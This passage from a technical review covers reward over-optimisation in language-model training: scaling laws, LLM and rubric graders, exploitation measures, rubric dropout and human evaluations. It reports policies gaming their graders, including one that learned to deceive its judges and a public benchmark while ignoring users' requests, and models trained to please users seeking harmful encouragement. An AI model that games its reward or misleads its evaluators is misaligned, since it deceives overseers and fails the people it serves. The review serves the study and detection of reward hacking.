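The formulas also give the best stopping point. For best-of-$n$, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is at a KL divergence of 6.25, which means choosing the best of about 1,400 outputs. The gain disappears at a divergence of 25, but reaching it would take about 200 billion outputs, so best-of-$n$ selection rarely goes that far. For reinforcement learning, quality peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. A long reinforcement learning run can reach that point much more easily than best-of-$n$ can, because each update starts from the policy the last one produced. Without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of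 the number of updates.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 outputs, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger graders had a smaller $\beta$, so their gains lasted longer. Graders trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its quality peaked at almost the same divergence.

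Gao and colleagues found that policies trained with and without the KL penalty had about the same quality at any given divergence, so the penalty did little more than stopping the run early would have. They warn that this could depend on their training settings.

Later experiments found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy on human comparisons without building a separate reward model. With GPT-4 standing in for people, win rates followed the reinforcement learning formula quite closely, though a quadratic in $d$ fit about as well. Over-optimisation therefore occurs even without a separate reward model. Aouad and colleagues, whose upper limit on quality appeared in the theory, used a stand-in with 70 billion parameters and graders with 0.6 to 4 billion. Their own formula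 explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the results.

### A policy that deceived its judges

Modern LLM judges can reason before they give a score, which makes them more accurate on standard tests. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning also makes them better graders for training. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b stood in for human graders and scored the outputs in about 164,000 training examples on a scale from 0 to 9. They then trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce these scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others also learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and reasoned before scoring.

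Before training, Liu and colleagues measured each judge's agreement with the stand-in on 738 examples, using Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement (multiplied here by 100). They then trained three small policies against the judges for up to 1,200 updates, and the stand-in scored the checkpoints on 1,000 new prompts.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the stand-in | What the stand-in's score for the policies did |
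|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics written by the stand-in | 89.7 | rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned without imitating the stand-in | 85.1 | did not reach a high level |
| 4B, reasoning imitated from the stand-in | 85.9 | rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning imitated from the stand-in | 89.3 | rose to a high level |

Agreement predicted these results poorly. The stand-in gave low scores to policies trained with the judge that had the highest agreement, and high scores to policies trained with a much smaller judge that had lower agreement. The two 4B judges differed by less than a point in agreement but had opposite results in training. The training reward didn't distinguish the judges either, because nearly all the policies ended up with close to the maximum score from their own judge. Among judges that didn't reason,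 larger ones delayed the fall, but none prevented it.

The stand-in's score for the policies trained with reasoning judges rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 updates and then very quickly. When Liu and colleagues read the outputs of one of these policies, built on Llama-3.1-8B, they found that it had largely stopped doing what users asked. It had learned to write text that misled the judges about the quality of its answers, and it did this consistently across the 100 examples they inspected. A developer who saw only the score curves would have concluded that reasoning judges solve the problem.

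The deception also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which another model, GPT-4.1, compares a policy's outputs with those of a fixed baseline. The policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and close to OpenAI's o3 (92.4%), both far more capable models. On the benchmark's hard prompts it scored only 39.1%. A second policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared outputs in pairs, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, also by misleading the judge. Liu and colleagues rewrote the stand-in's instructions several times to warn it about the trick, but the stand-in still failed to detect the trick.

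Only the judges that had learned the stand-in's reasoning led to this behaviour. One plausible explanation is that a judge trained only on scores has its own weaknesses, and the stand-in can detect when a policy exploits them. A judge that copies the stand-in's reasoning may also copy its weaknesses, so a policy that learns to fool the judge can also fool the stand-in. This can't be the whole explanation, because the policy also fooled GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training.

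A human reader quickly saw what two strong judges had got wrong, but this case was easy because the outputs were obviously useless to the person who asked. A policy that gives a fluent answer with a subtle mistake is much harder to catch.

### Measuring how often the grader gives false credit

With rubric graders, researchers can check each criterion separately and see which parts of the reward a policy has earned, which a single score for each checkpoint doesn't show. Mahmoud and colleagues did this in the medical and science runs described earlier, using a panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). They trained policies against either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. On the starting model's medical answers, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria and the strong one on 92.1%.

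Their main measure, the *exploitation rate*, is the share of newly earned credit that the panel considers undeserved. They computed it every 25 updates on 300 test prompts:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

Here $w$ is a criterion's weight. $N$ is 1 if the grader credits the criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. $J$ is 1 if all three panel models reject the credit, and 0 if any of them accepts it.

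The three criteria for the sodium bicarbonate question are applying the formula (weight 5), recommending about 150 milliequivalents at first (weight 5), and explaining why the first correction is only partial (weight 4). Suppose the grader credited only the formula at update 100, and credits all three criteria at update 125. The new answer recommends 150 but says only that doctors should "correct gradually", without giving a reason. All three panel models accept the recommendation and reject the explanation. The formula was already credited at update 100, so it doesn't count. The newly credited weight is 5 + 4 = 9, of which 4 is undeserved, so the exploitation rate is 4/9, or 44%. The measure tends to be too low, because the rate would be zero if even one panel model had accepted the explanation.

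With the weak grader, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. In medicine, the rise under the weak grader was about the same for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters as for the original 7-billion-parameter policy.

The rate is the share of new credit that is false, so it can rise because real improvements become rarer, even if the policy collects no more false credit than before. But results on HealthBench, an outside test, support the conclusion that the weak grader did harm. The policy trained against the weak grader peaked at 0.293 at update 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by update 450. The policy trained against the strong grader was still improving at the end of the run, when it reached 0.316.

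The policies gained false credit through ordinary grading errors. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model summarise the reason for each of 53,447 false credits and sorted the reasons into groups. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the output met only some of them. In 35%, the grader credited something that the output had implied or left out. In 29%, the output mentioned a related idea or the right general topic but not the specific claim. These shares hardly changed during training and were nearly the same for both graders, although the weak grader made about seven times as many such errors. A developer who studies a grader's mistakes before training might therefore learn what kinds of false credit to expect, but not how much the policy will receive.

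The panel's three models scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1 against experts' pass-or-fail labels, which is in the range of agreement between human experts on similar tests. Mahmoud and colleagues treat the panel as a stronger reference than the training graders, but they don't assume it is always right. Requiring all three models to agree gives some protection against the quirks of any one of them.

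### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Checking every criterion with three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a signal that needs no judge. Their *self-internalization gap* measures how much a policy's writing changes when it is given the rubric.

First, they put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten answers to each test prompt. They then compute how likely the same policy would be to write those answers without the rubric. The gap is the difference between the two average log-probabilities per token (a token is a word or part of a word):

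$$\Delta = \text{average}\big[\log p(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt}) - \log p(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt, rubric})\big]$$

If the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.7 with it, the gap is −0.2. A gap near zero means that the policy already writes much as it would if it were given the rubric.

Within each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 updates of each other. The training grader's reward peaked at or near the last checkpoint in every run, so it was not useful for deciding when to stop training.

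This measure is an easy way to notice that a policy has stopped learning from its rubric, but it can't show whether the rubric is good. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap kept shrinking until the end, while the answers got worse by another measure.

### When the rubric is at fault

Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel of models compare pairs of answers, one from the starting model and one from the policy trained against the strong grader. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the medical rubrics, but the same panel preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it judged without rubrics.

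The same strong models gave both sets of verdicts, so grader error can't explain this reversal. Their ratings on seven-point scales suggest why the verdicts reversed. The trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Their overall quality rating fell by 1.02 points.

The rubrics mostly reward answers for what they include. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to facts, disclaimers or formatting that should be present, and only 8.6% to checking that claims are true or that something undesirable is absent. During training, the share of "presence" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more false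 ones. Listing what a good medical answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways an answer could mislead.

The strong grader reduced this damage but did not eliminate it. In medicine, overall quality fell less than half as much with the strong grader as with the weak one. In science, the drop shrank from 1.65 points to 0.31. Even in that best case, judges without a rubric preferred the trained policy in only 37.6% of comparisons.

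The judges without a rubric may have given too much weight to brevity, and a clinician might prefer a long answer that covers a rare danger. But LLM judges are better known for favouring long answers, so this preference for shorter ones is harder to dismiss as the usual bias. The increase in false claims also supports it. No clinicians compared these answers, so the experiment can't show which ones they would have chosen.

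### Rubric dropout

A developer can make exploitable criteria a less reliable source of reward by leaving some criteria out at each update. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every update. All 16 outputs for a prompt were graded on the same shortened rubric, so their grades remained comparable. A policy that has learned to open every answer with a neat summary then earns credit for good organisation only some of the time, while an answer that is better in many respects scores well on almost any selection of criteria.

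In one experiment, Qwen3 models were trained with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, stood in for people. The test questions came from different datasets than the training prompts. When the 8-billion-parameter policy was trained without dropout, its score from Claude on difficult medical questions peaked at 31.2% around update 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. On science questions, its score from Claude fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

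| 8B policy | Medicine: peak | Medicine: average over updates 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: average over updates 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% dropped | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. It had little effect on the peak, especially in medicine. The best checkpoint without dropout (31.2) was better than the late average with it (30.1). A team that measures quality during the run and stops at the peak would therefore gain little from dropout in medicine and perhaps two points in science. Dropout is most useful to a team that can't measure quality often enough to find the peak.

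Removing 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results late in training than removing none. Yang and colleagues also tried removing criteria with similar meanings together, so that a near-copy of a missing criterion couldn't keep rewarding the same shortcut. This improved the results further. Most of these comparisons used one run per setting, so small differences may be due to chance.

Yang and colleagues argue that the shape of the curves can be trusted even if the stand-in is biased. If the stand-in scores everything five points too low, its whole curve shifts down by five points, but this can't make the curve fall while the grader's rises. The argument holds only for a bias that affects all outputs equally. If the stand-in gives lower scores to answers with headings and the policy learns to use more headings, the stand-in's curve will fall even if quality stays the same. Yang and colleagues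 acknowledge that errors can change with the policy, and they also examined the outputs. Late in training without dropout, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit. A real decline in quality is therefore a much more likely explanation than a change in the stand-in's errors.

### Tests against known answers

On tasks with a known answer, researchers can check graders without relying on a stand-in. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a policy trained on legal questions. Its proxy reward rose during training, but its accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. After training, it missed 141 questions it had previously answered correctly and corrected only 4 earlier mistakes. Its answers also became 86 words longer on average and used more legal jargon and citations. Much of the damage may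 have come early. On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy was 50% after 15 updates and 33% after 45, when the logged KL divergence was still below 0.01. A policy can evidently become much worse while its KL divergence from its starting point remains small.

Checking a judge against known answers can also reveal errors that its overall figures hide. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (November 2026) audited judges on questions about perovskite solar cells. The systems under test used retrieval, looking up source material before answering. In one comparison, the judge reported an accuracy of 20.8%, when the true figure was 20.4%. But it had rejected 33.2% of the correct answers and accepted 8.9% of the wrong ones. These errors nearly cancelled out because there were about four times as many wrong answers as correct ones. Out of 1,000 answers,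 the judge would have rejected about 68 of the 204 correct ones and accepted about 71 of the 796 wrong ones.

This kind of cancellation is dangerous in training because a policy that learns to produce more of the wrong answers the judge accepts will raise its reported accuracy, even though the judge seemed perfectly calibrated at the start.

The audit also tested how well a judge ranked the retrieval systems, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and averages 0 for a random one. Qwen3-14B scored 0.73 when it had the reference answer, 0.33 when it had the retrieved passages instead, and 0.07 when it had only the question and the answer being judged. Stand-in judges on open-ended tasks often have no reference answer, so their success on tasks with one may be weak evidence of how well they judge without one.

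Better judges seem to make hacking less severe. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking* (2026) trained policies on mathematics problems using 12 combinations of judge and policy. Judges that were better at separating right from wrong answers before training were fooled less by the end, with a correlation of −0.69. The study found no clear relationship between a judge's quality and how soon hacking began, but 12 combinations are too few to rule one out.

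### Predicting which flaw a policy will find

Most of these experiments detect hacking after it has begun. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, tried to predict it before training. They studied 14 kinds of worthless answer that LLM judges sometimes accept as correct solutions to mathematics problems, such as a stray symbol or a stock opening phrase. A policy can learn such an answer only if it produces it and the judge rewards it, so they multiplied the two rates to get the flaw's *exposure*:

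$$\text{exposure} = N \times \text{share of the policy's outputs} \times \text{share the judge accepts}$$

A flaw's exposure is the expected number of times per update that the starting policy would earn a reward from it. With $N$ outputs per update, this is $N$ times the share of outputs that have the flaw, times the rate at which the judge accepts it. The runs used 256 outputs per update. A flaw that appears in 2% of outputs and that the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of 3.1. One that appears in 0.3% of outputs has an exposure of 0.8, even if the judge always accepts it. The prediction is that the policy will exploit the first flaw before the second.

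Lyu and colleagues ran 36 training runs with seven judges, and the policy exploited some flaw in 12 of them. In all 12, the first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The flaw that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6, and the one that the policy produced most often came first in only 2. In these runs, the policy never came to exploit a flaw with an exposure below 1.92 within the 300 updates. They also recorded predictions in advance for ten further runs, and named the right flaw in three of the four runs where a rule blocked one flaw and in all six runs with only two flaws to choose from.

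Exposure also explains how a more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. One judge in the study was 97.9% accurate on a standard test and another was 93.3% accurate. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs, but the other in only one of three. The more accurate judge was more likely to accept some of the worthless answers that the policies tended to produce.

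All the exploitation happened on hard problems. If a policy rarely solves a problem, a worthless answer that the grader accepts may be the only one in its group of eight to earn a reward, and GRPO then gives it a very large advantage. On an easy problem where six of the eight outputs earn a reward, each rewarded output's advantage is less than a quarter as large. A team that wants to find hacking early should therefore look first at the prompts its policy solves least often.

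These predictions have limits. Only 19 of the untrained policy's 174,760 outputs fell into any of the 14 groups of worthless answers, so Lyu and colleagues had to teach the policy to produce them before training began. In control runs without this step, no exploitation occurred within 300 updates. The method also predicts only the first flaw the policy exploits, and in several runs the policy later switched to a different one that the judge accepted more often. Finally, an audit can cover only flaws that somebody has thought of. The deceptive policy of Liu and colleagues seems to have developed its strategy over many hundreds of updates, and a list made beforehand probably would not have included it.

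*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) forecasts the change in people's own ratings. In one test, the researchers used human ratings of 480 summaries to predict how much average ratings would rise on another 1,120 if the choice of summaries shifted slightly towards those that a reward model or an LLM judge scored higher. So far the method works for small shifts among existing outputs, which differ greatly from a full training run.

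### Shared blind spots

The choice of stand-in can change the results greatly. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tested whether rubrics written by language models would reward answers that broke a known requirement. It kept the answers and grades fixed and changed only the system that decided whether an answer really broke the requirement. The measured exploitation rate ranged from 33.3% to 75.6% across three versions of that system. Exploitation rates from experiments that used different stand-ins are therefore hard to compare. Changes over time within one experiment are safer to interpret.

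A panel helps if its members make different mistakes. If three judges each miss a certain kind of fault 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority misses it about 10% of the time. But if they all miss the same cases, the majority still misses it 20% of the time, as often as a single judge.

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) found that judges from different laboratories can share many of their errors. Yue and Vance trained small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with LLM judges as graders. The judges saw no answer key and were made strict so that the models would learn to abstain. Four judges from four laboratories tended to reject the same correct answers. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three did too in 76 to 88% of cases.

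The capitals of former countries, such as Yugoslavia, were among the correct answers that the judges tended to reject. With one of the judges as grader, a model built on Llama-3.1-8B came to refuse to name 98% of the former capitals it had known before training, because the judge had rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers of this kind in the training data. Models trained with a majority vote of five judges still refused to name 85 to 95% of the former capitals they had known. The problem was not visible in the models' overall accuracy or refusal rate.

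These judges were small, with 8 to 13 billion parameters, and a stronger stand-in might not be uncertain about the same answers. When Yue and Vance used the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the grader, the models lost none of the capitals. But they used Sonnet at its normal threshold, and one of the small judges also caused no loss at its normal threshold, so the experiment doesn't show whether using a stronger grader would have been enough to prevent the problem.

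Because the stand-in and the grader can share blind spots, a rise in the stand-in's score is weaker evidence than a fall. If the stand-in's score falls while the proxy reward rises, the stand-in has at least detected a difference that the grader missed, though it may be wrong about which output is better. If both rise, the policy may have improved, or it may have found outputs that both overrate. The curves can't distinguish these cases, as the deceptive policy showed.

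Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their design is that people's labels don't always match what those people want. In an earlier experiment at OpenAI, people watched videos of a robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. The robot learned to hold its hand between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball. A stand-in model that agreed perfectly with the human labellers would have rewarded this too.

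## Training runs judged by people

Model judges cost little enough to score every checkpoint, but their scores show only how another model rates the outputs. Researchers have asked people to judge trained policies far less often, and usually only at the end of a run. The earliest of these studies found that a policy can have a high win rate even when it has learned the wrong thing.

### Labellers who rewarded copying

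In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) hired labellers to pick the best of four outputs from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They fitted a reward model to these choices and trained a policy to score highly on it. In two tasks, the policy continued a passage from a book in either a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. After training with 5,000 choices, labellers preferred the policy to the starting model in 86 to 88% of comparisons. Four times as much data made no clear difference.

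The results for summaries of news articles and Reddit posts were harder to interpret. After 60,000 choices by labellers, the policy had learned to copy whole sentences from the source and leave out irrelevant openings. Labellers preferred these extracts to human-written summaries, but not to a baseline that copied the first three sentences.

Labellers were told to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, which probably explains much of this, since copying a sentence is an easy way to be accurate. Ziegler and colleagues also suspected that some labellers looked for copied text as a quick way to confirm that a summary was correct. The win rate accurately reflected the labellers' choices, but anyone who saw only the comparison with human-written summaries would have concluded that the policy summarised better than people do. Comparing the policy with a trivial baseline showed how little it had learned.

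The labellers also disagreed with the researchers about what a good output was. Researchers picked the same output as one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, but they agreed with the hired labellers on only 46% of Reddit summaries and 38% of cheerful continuations. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to test a policy with the same labellers whose choices had trained it, because success shows only that the policy has learned to produce outputs those labellers prefer. The researchers also reused the judgements that tracked the policy's progress as training data for the reward model, so those judgements weren't an independent check.

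One of their comparisons supports the theoretical argument that a grader needs fresh outputs. They trained two policies to summarise Reddit posts. The first policy's reward model kept learning from the policy's new outputs, while the second's had seen only outputs from the starting model. Labellers preferred the first policy in 71% of comparisons, and the second policy often wrote inaccurate summaries. Fresh data made no difference on the simpler style tasks.

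### When people's preference peaked

In OpenAI's next study of summarisation, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) trained and monitored their labellers much more closely. The labellers agreed with the researchers on about 77% of comparisons, roughly as often as the researchers agreed with one another. Labellers preferred summaries from a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones in 61% of comparisons, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human-written summaries.

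Stiennon and colleagues tested the effect of heavier training by optimising a range of policies against one reward model, allowing some to move much further from the starting model than others. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation increased their preference for the policies' summaries, but further optimisation reduced it, while the preference predicted by the reward model kept rising. Among the most heavily optimised policies, those with higher predicted preference tended to have lower actual preference, and some summaries from these policies had degenerated into misspelled pleas for help.

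This experiment showed over-optimisation with people as the judges, two years before Gao and colleagues found similar curves using a stand-in for human judges. It used an early version of the reward model, and a developer checking the outputs would have stopped training long before they reached their worst. But people's preference for the outputs began to fall well before the outputs became absurd, so reading a few samples would not have been enough to find where preference peaked.

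The study also tested ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts the words a summary shares with a reference. ROUGE scores matched labellers' preferences on about 57% of pairs from models that had only imitated human summaries. On pairs from the policies trained on human feedback, which wrote better summaries, the match fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

### How Meta rationed human evaluation

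Meta trained its 2023 chat model, Llama 2, in successive versions. It used its latest reward models to choose the most promising candidates and relied on human evaluation only for the major versions.

Using a reward model in place of human raters saves money only if its scores follow people's judgements. To check this, Meta had three annotators rate answers to a set of test prompts on a seven-point scale. Answers with higher reward-model scores also tended to get higher human ratings. The check was useful because the reward models had learned only from comparisons between pairs of answers, so the score of a single answer might not have reflected its quality.

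Meta's report cites Goodhart's law as a reason not to rely on this check alone, so the developers also scored their policies with a more general reward model trained on public preference datasets. Disagreement between the two reward models would have been a sign that the policy was exploiting the main one. The developers saw no such disagreement, and suggested that updating the reward model with comparisons of the latest policy's outputs may have prevented it. This comparison can still miss errors that both reward models share.

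Meta also compared versions using labels it already had to collect. In every round, annotators compared pairs of answers to supply new training data. The developers drew answers from both the new version and the previous one, so the same labels showed whether the new version was worse.

In the final results, GPT-4 and human raters both favored Llama 2 over ChatGPT, but GPT-4 gave it a clear lead while people rated the two nearly even. With GPT-4 as the judge, the latest version of Llama 2 won more than 60% of comparisons. In a human evaluation on about 4,000 prompts, with three raters for each, the largest Llama 2 model won 36%, tied 31.5% and lost the rest, a win rate of about 52% if ties count as half a win. The two tests used different prompts, so the difference in judges may not explain the whole gap.

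### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

In Meta's check, one reward model broadly agreed with people. A developer choosing among several reward models needs to know which measure of a reward model predicts how much people will like a policy trained with it. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They used nine reward models to train nine policies and had the public judge the policies. They call the resulting benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations.

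All nine policies started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It produced 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored every response. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response became "chosen" and a response from a randomly drawn rank became "rejected". Frick and colleagues then trained one policy on each reward model's pairs, keeping everything else the same.

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website, judged the policies by asking a question, seeing answers from two anonymous models and voting for the better one. The site collected 12,190 votes in six days, about 2,000 for each model. The table gives the resulting Elo-type scores and the win rate against the starting model that each score implies.

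| Reward model used for training | Score of the policy | Implied win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 1216 | 55% |
| Athene 8B | 1209 | 54% |
| InternLM2 7B | 1204 | 54% |
| OffsetBias 8B | 1200 | 53% |
| ArmoRM 8B | 1189 | 52% |
| *Starting model, no further training* | 1178 | 50% |
| Skywork 8B | 1176 | 50% |
| Skywork 27B | 1173 | 49% |
| InternLM2 20B | 1173 | 49% |
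| Nemotron 340B | 1172 | 49% |

The scores have a margin of error of about ten points, so only the top four policies are clearly better than the starting model. Training with the bottom four reward models produced no improvement that users could detect, although Frick and colleagues had picked popular, high-scoring reward models. Larger reward models did not consistently produce better policies either. The largest, with 340 billion parameters, produced the policy with the lowest score, and the smaller InternLM2 reward model produced a better policy than the larger one.

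They then compared these results with many measures of the reward models. The best predictor was plain accuracy on 16,038 earlier votes from the same website, meaning how often the reward model preferred the response the voter had preferred. A reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories predicted the results better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. One explanation is that a policy can exploit a weakness in any category, even if the reward model is good in the others.

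Frick and colleagues also used each reward model to rank the 20 chat models whose responses appear in the earlier votes, and checked how closely its ranking matched people's. The closeness of the match had almost no correlation with the quality of the trained policy. Ranking whole systems is easier than judging single responses, because errors on individual responses average out over many comparisons. Errors have much less chance to cancel in training, which depends on which of several responses to the same prompt gets the higher score.

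Scores on RewardBench, the standard benchmark for reward models at the time, correlated negatively with the votes. But all nine reward models scored high on it, and the remaining differences between them may be mostly noise or the result of tuning to the benchmark. The finding therefore doesn't show that RewardBench fails to separate good reward models from bad ones.

Nine policies are also a small sample for estimating correlations. Frick and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.77 for their benchmark, but with nine data points the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. They examined dozens of combinations of measures and categories, so the highest correlation is likely to be an overestimate. The training prompts, the earlier votes and the final votes came largely from one website, which should make its votes a better predictor in this study than they would be elsewhere.

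The biggest limitation is that Frick and colleagues trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the chosen response in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely. The reward model graded only the starting model's responses, once, before training. Online reinforcement learning, which grades new outputs at every update, gives the policy many more opportunities to exploit the grader's errors. Frick and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that measures of resistance to over-optimisation may matter more in online training.

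Their benchmark includes such a measure, in which each reward model chooses the best of up to 32 responses to problems with checkable answers. On a set of programming problems, many reward models chose correct programs less often when they had more responses to choose from. The accuracy that best predicted the votes in the DPO experiment might therefore be a poorer guide for online training. Nobody has repeated the experiment with online training at this scale.

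### What later benchmarks can predict

RewardBench 2, a harder successor from 2025, tests reward models on factual accuracy, following precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and questions with several equally good answers. A higher score on it doesn't guarantee better training. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a reward model from the Skywork series scored 84.1 on the benchmark and a rubric grader scored 77.0. When each was used to train a copy of the same 7-billion-parameter policy, the Skywork model raised the policy's average score on three tests by 3.9 points, while the rubric grader raised it by 6.9.

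The difference came from instruction-following, which programs can check. On one such test, the score of the policy trained with the Skywork model fell from 57.1 to 56.1, while the score of the one trained with the rubric grader rose to 64.7. The Skywork model's policy did slightly better on the writing test. The benchmark's overall score doesn't show this kind of difference. No people rated the policies in this comparison.

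Another weakness of reward models is that they can give equally good answers different scores, when the scores should be nearly the same. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) found this oversensitivity in four leading reward models on the RewardBench 2 questions that have several good answers, so their ranking of those answers is meaningless. An accuracy test with one right and one wrong answer can't detect this problem, but a policy trained with GRPO would still learn from the score differences.

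Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that researchers keep rediscovering problems like these because those who work on reward models and those who work on evaluation metrics rarely read each other's work. Both tools score outputs and are meant to predict human judgements, but reward models are used to train a system and metrics to measure one. Both also tend to reward length, confident wording and style. In a sample of papers from 2021 to 2025, citations from either field to the other made up less than 10% of the total.

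To show that the separation has a drawback, Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, a 2022 metric with only 550 million parameters, on the hard part of a translation benchmark for reward models. For translations from English into Chinese, it picked the version that people preferred in 86% of cases, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. For translations into English, it scored 59%, well below GPT-4o's 71% from German and 77% from Chinese. The result is a good reason to include older metrics in such benchmarks, but it doesn't show that they are better in general.

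A second experiment bears more directly on whether LLM judges can replace people. Gehrmann asked several of them whether 7,793 summaries were faithful to their source articles, and none matched the human verdict on more than about 74% of the summaries. A model trained specifically on this type of data followed people's verdicts more closely. Two of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other 89% of the time, whereas human annotators in the original study agreed 73% of the time. High agreement between strong judges may therefore mean only that they rely on the same features of the text.

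Gehrmann wants the fields to share data, methods and ways of testing graders, but not to merge. Once developers train against a metric, it can no longer measure progress independently, so a field with a single set of graders would have no way to check them. The same reason for keeping human evaluation out of training applies to the automated measures developers use between human evaluations, so even a grader good enough to train with may be more valuable if a team keeps it out of training.

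### Agreement on direction, disagreement on size

Some papers on new training methods now include a small human check of the result. Weng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter policy for about 800 updates against a reward that combined a rubric, an overall rating and programs that check explicit constraints. They then compared the trained policy's answers with the starting model's on 150 prompts from three public benchmarks. Three non-experts and four LLM judges assessed every pair without knowing which model wrote which answer.

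| Judge | Trained policy wins | Ties | Trained policy loses | Win rate with ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people, majority vote | 50.7% | 40.7% | 8.7% | 71% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.0% | 25.3% | 14.7% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.7% | 26.7% | 14.7% | 72% |
| GLM-4.7 | 56.7% | 26.7% | 16.7% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 62.0% | 23.3% | 14.7% | 74% |

People and automated judges both rated the trained policy better overall. The automated judges recorded more wins for it than people did, but also more losses. With ties counted as half a win, the human and automated win rates are almost identical. With ties excluded, people favoured the trained policy more strongly, at 85% against 77 to 81% for the automated judges.

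Most of the disagreement is therefore about how often two answers are equally good, and people and LLM judges produced ties in different ways. A person could choose "tie". Each LLM judge compared every pair twice, once in each order, and Weng and colleagues also recorded a tie when its two verdicts conflicted. The three people also differed among themselves, giving the trained policy between 45 and 55% wins. The 150 pairs give strong evidence for the direction, but they can't settle a difference of a few points in the margin. Weng and colleagues describe the comparison as a diagnostic check, not a full human evaluation.

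In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models to please simulated users, some of whom wanted encouragement for a harmful plan, such as taking up smoking to stay thin. Throughout each training run, GPT-4.1-mini rated how far the responses exploited these users. To validate its ratings, the three researchers rated 150 responses themselves, without seeing its scores or knowing which model and training step the responses came from.

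The automated judge ranked the responses about as well as a person did. Its rank correlation with the average of two researchers' ratings was 0.83, compared with 0.82 for the third researcher. But in two of the three settings it rated responses as less harmful than the researchers did. Eshuijs and colleagues therefore use its scores to track relative changes during training, not to measure how harmful a policy is.

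This use of the judge is sensible, but it depends on the error staying roughly constant. If a judge underrates severe harm more than mild harm, it will also underestimate how much worse a policy has become. A judge that ranks harm correctly will probably detect a change, but a developer who will release a policy only if its harm is below a fixed limit also needs the judge's absolute scores to be accurate.

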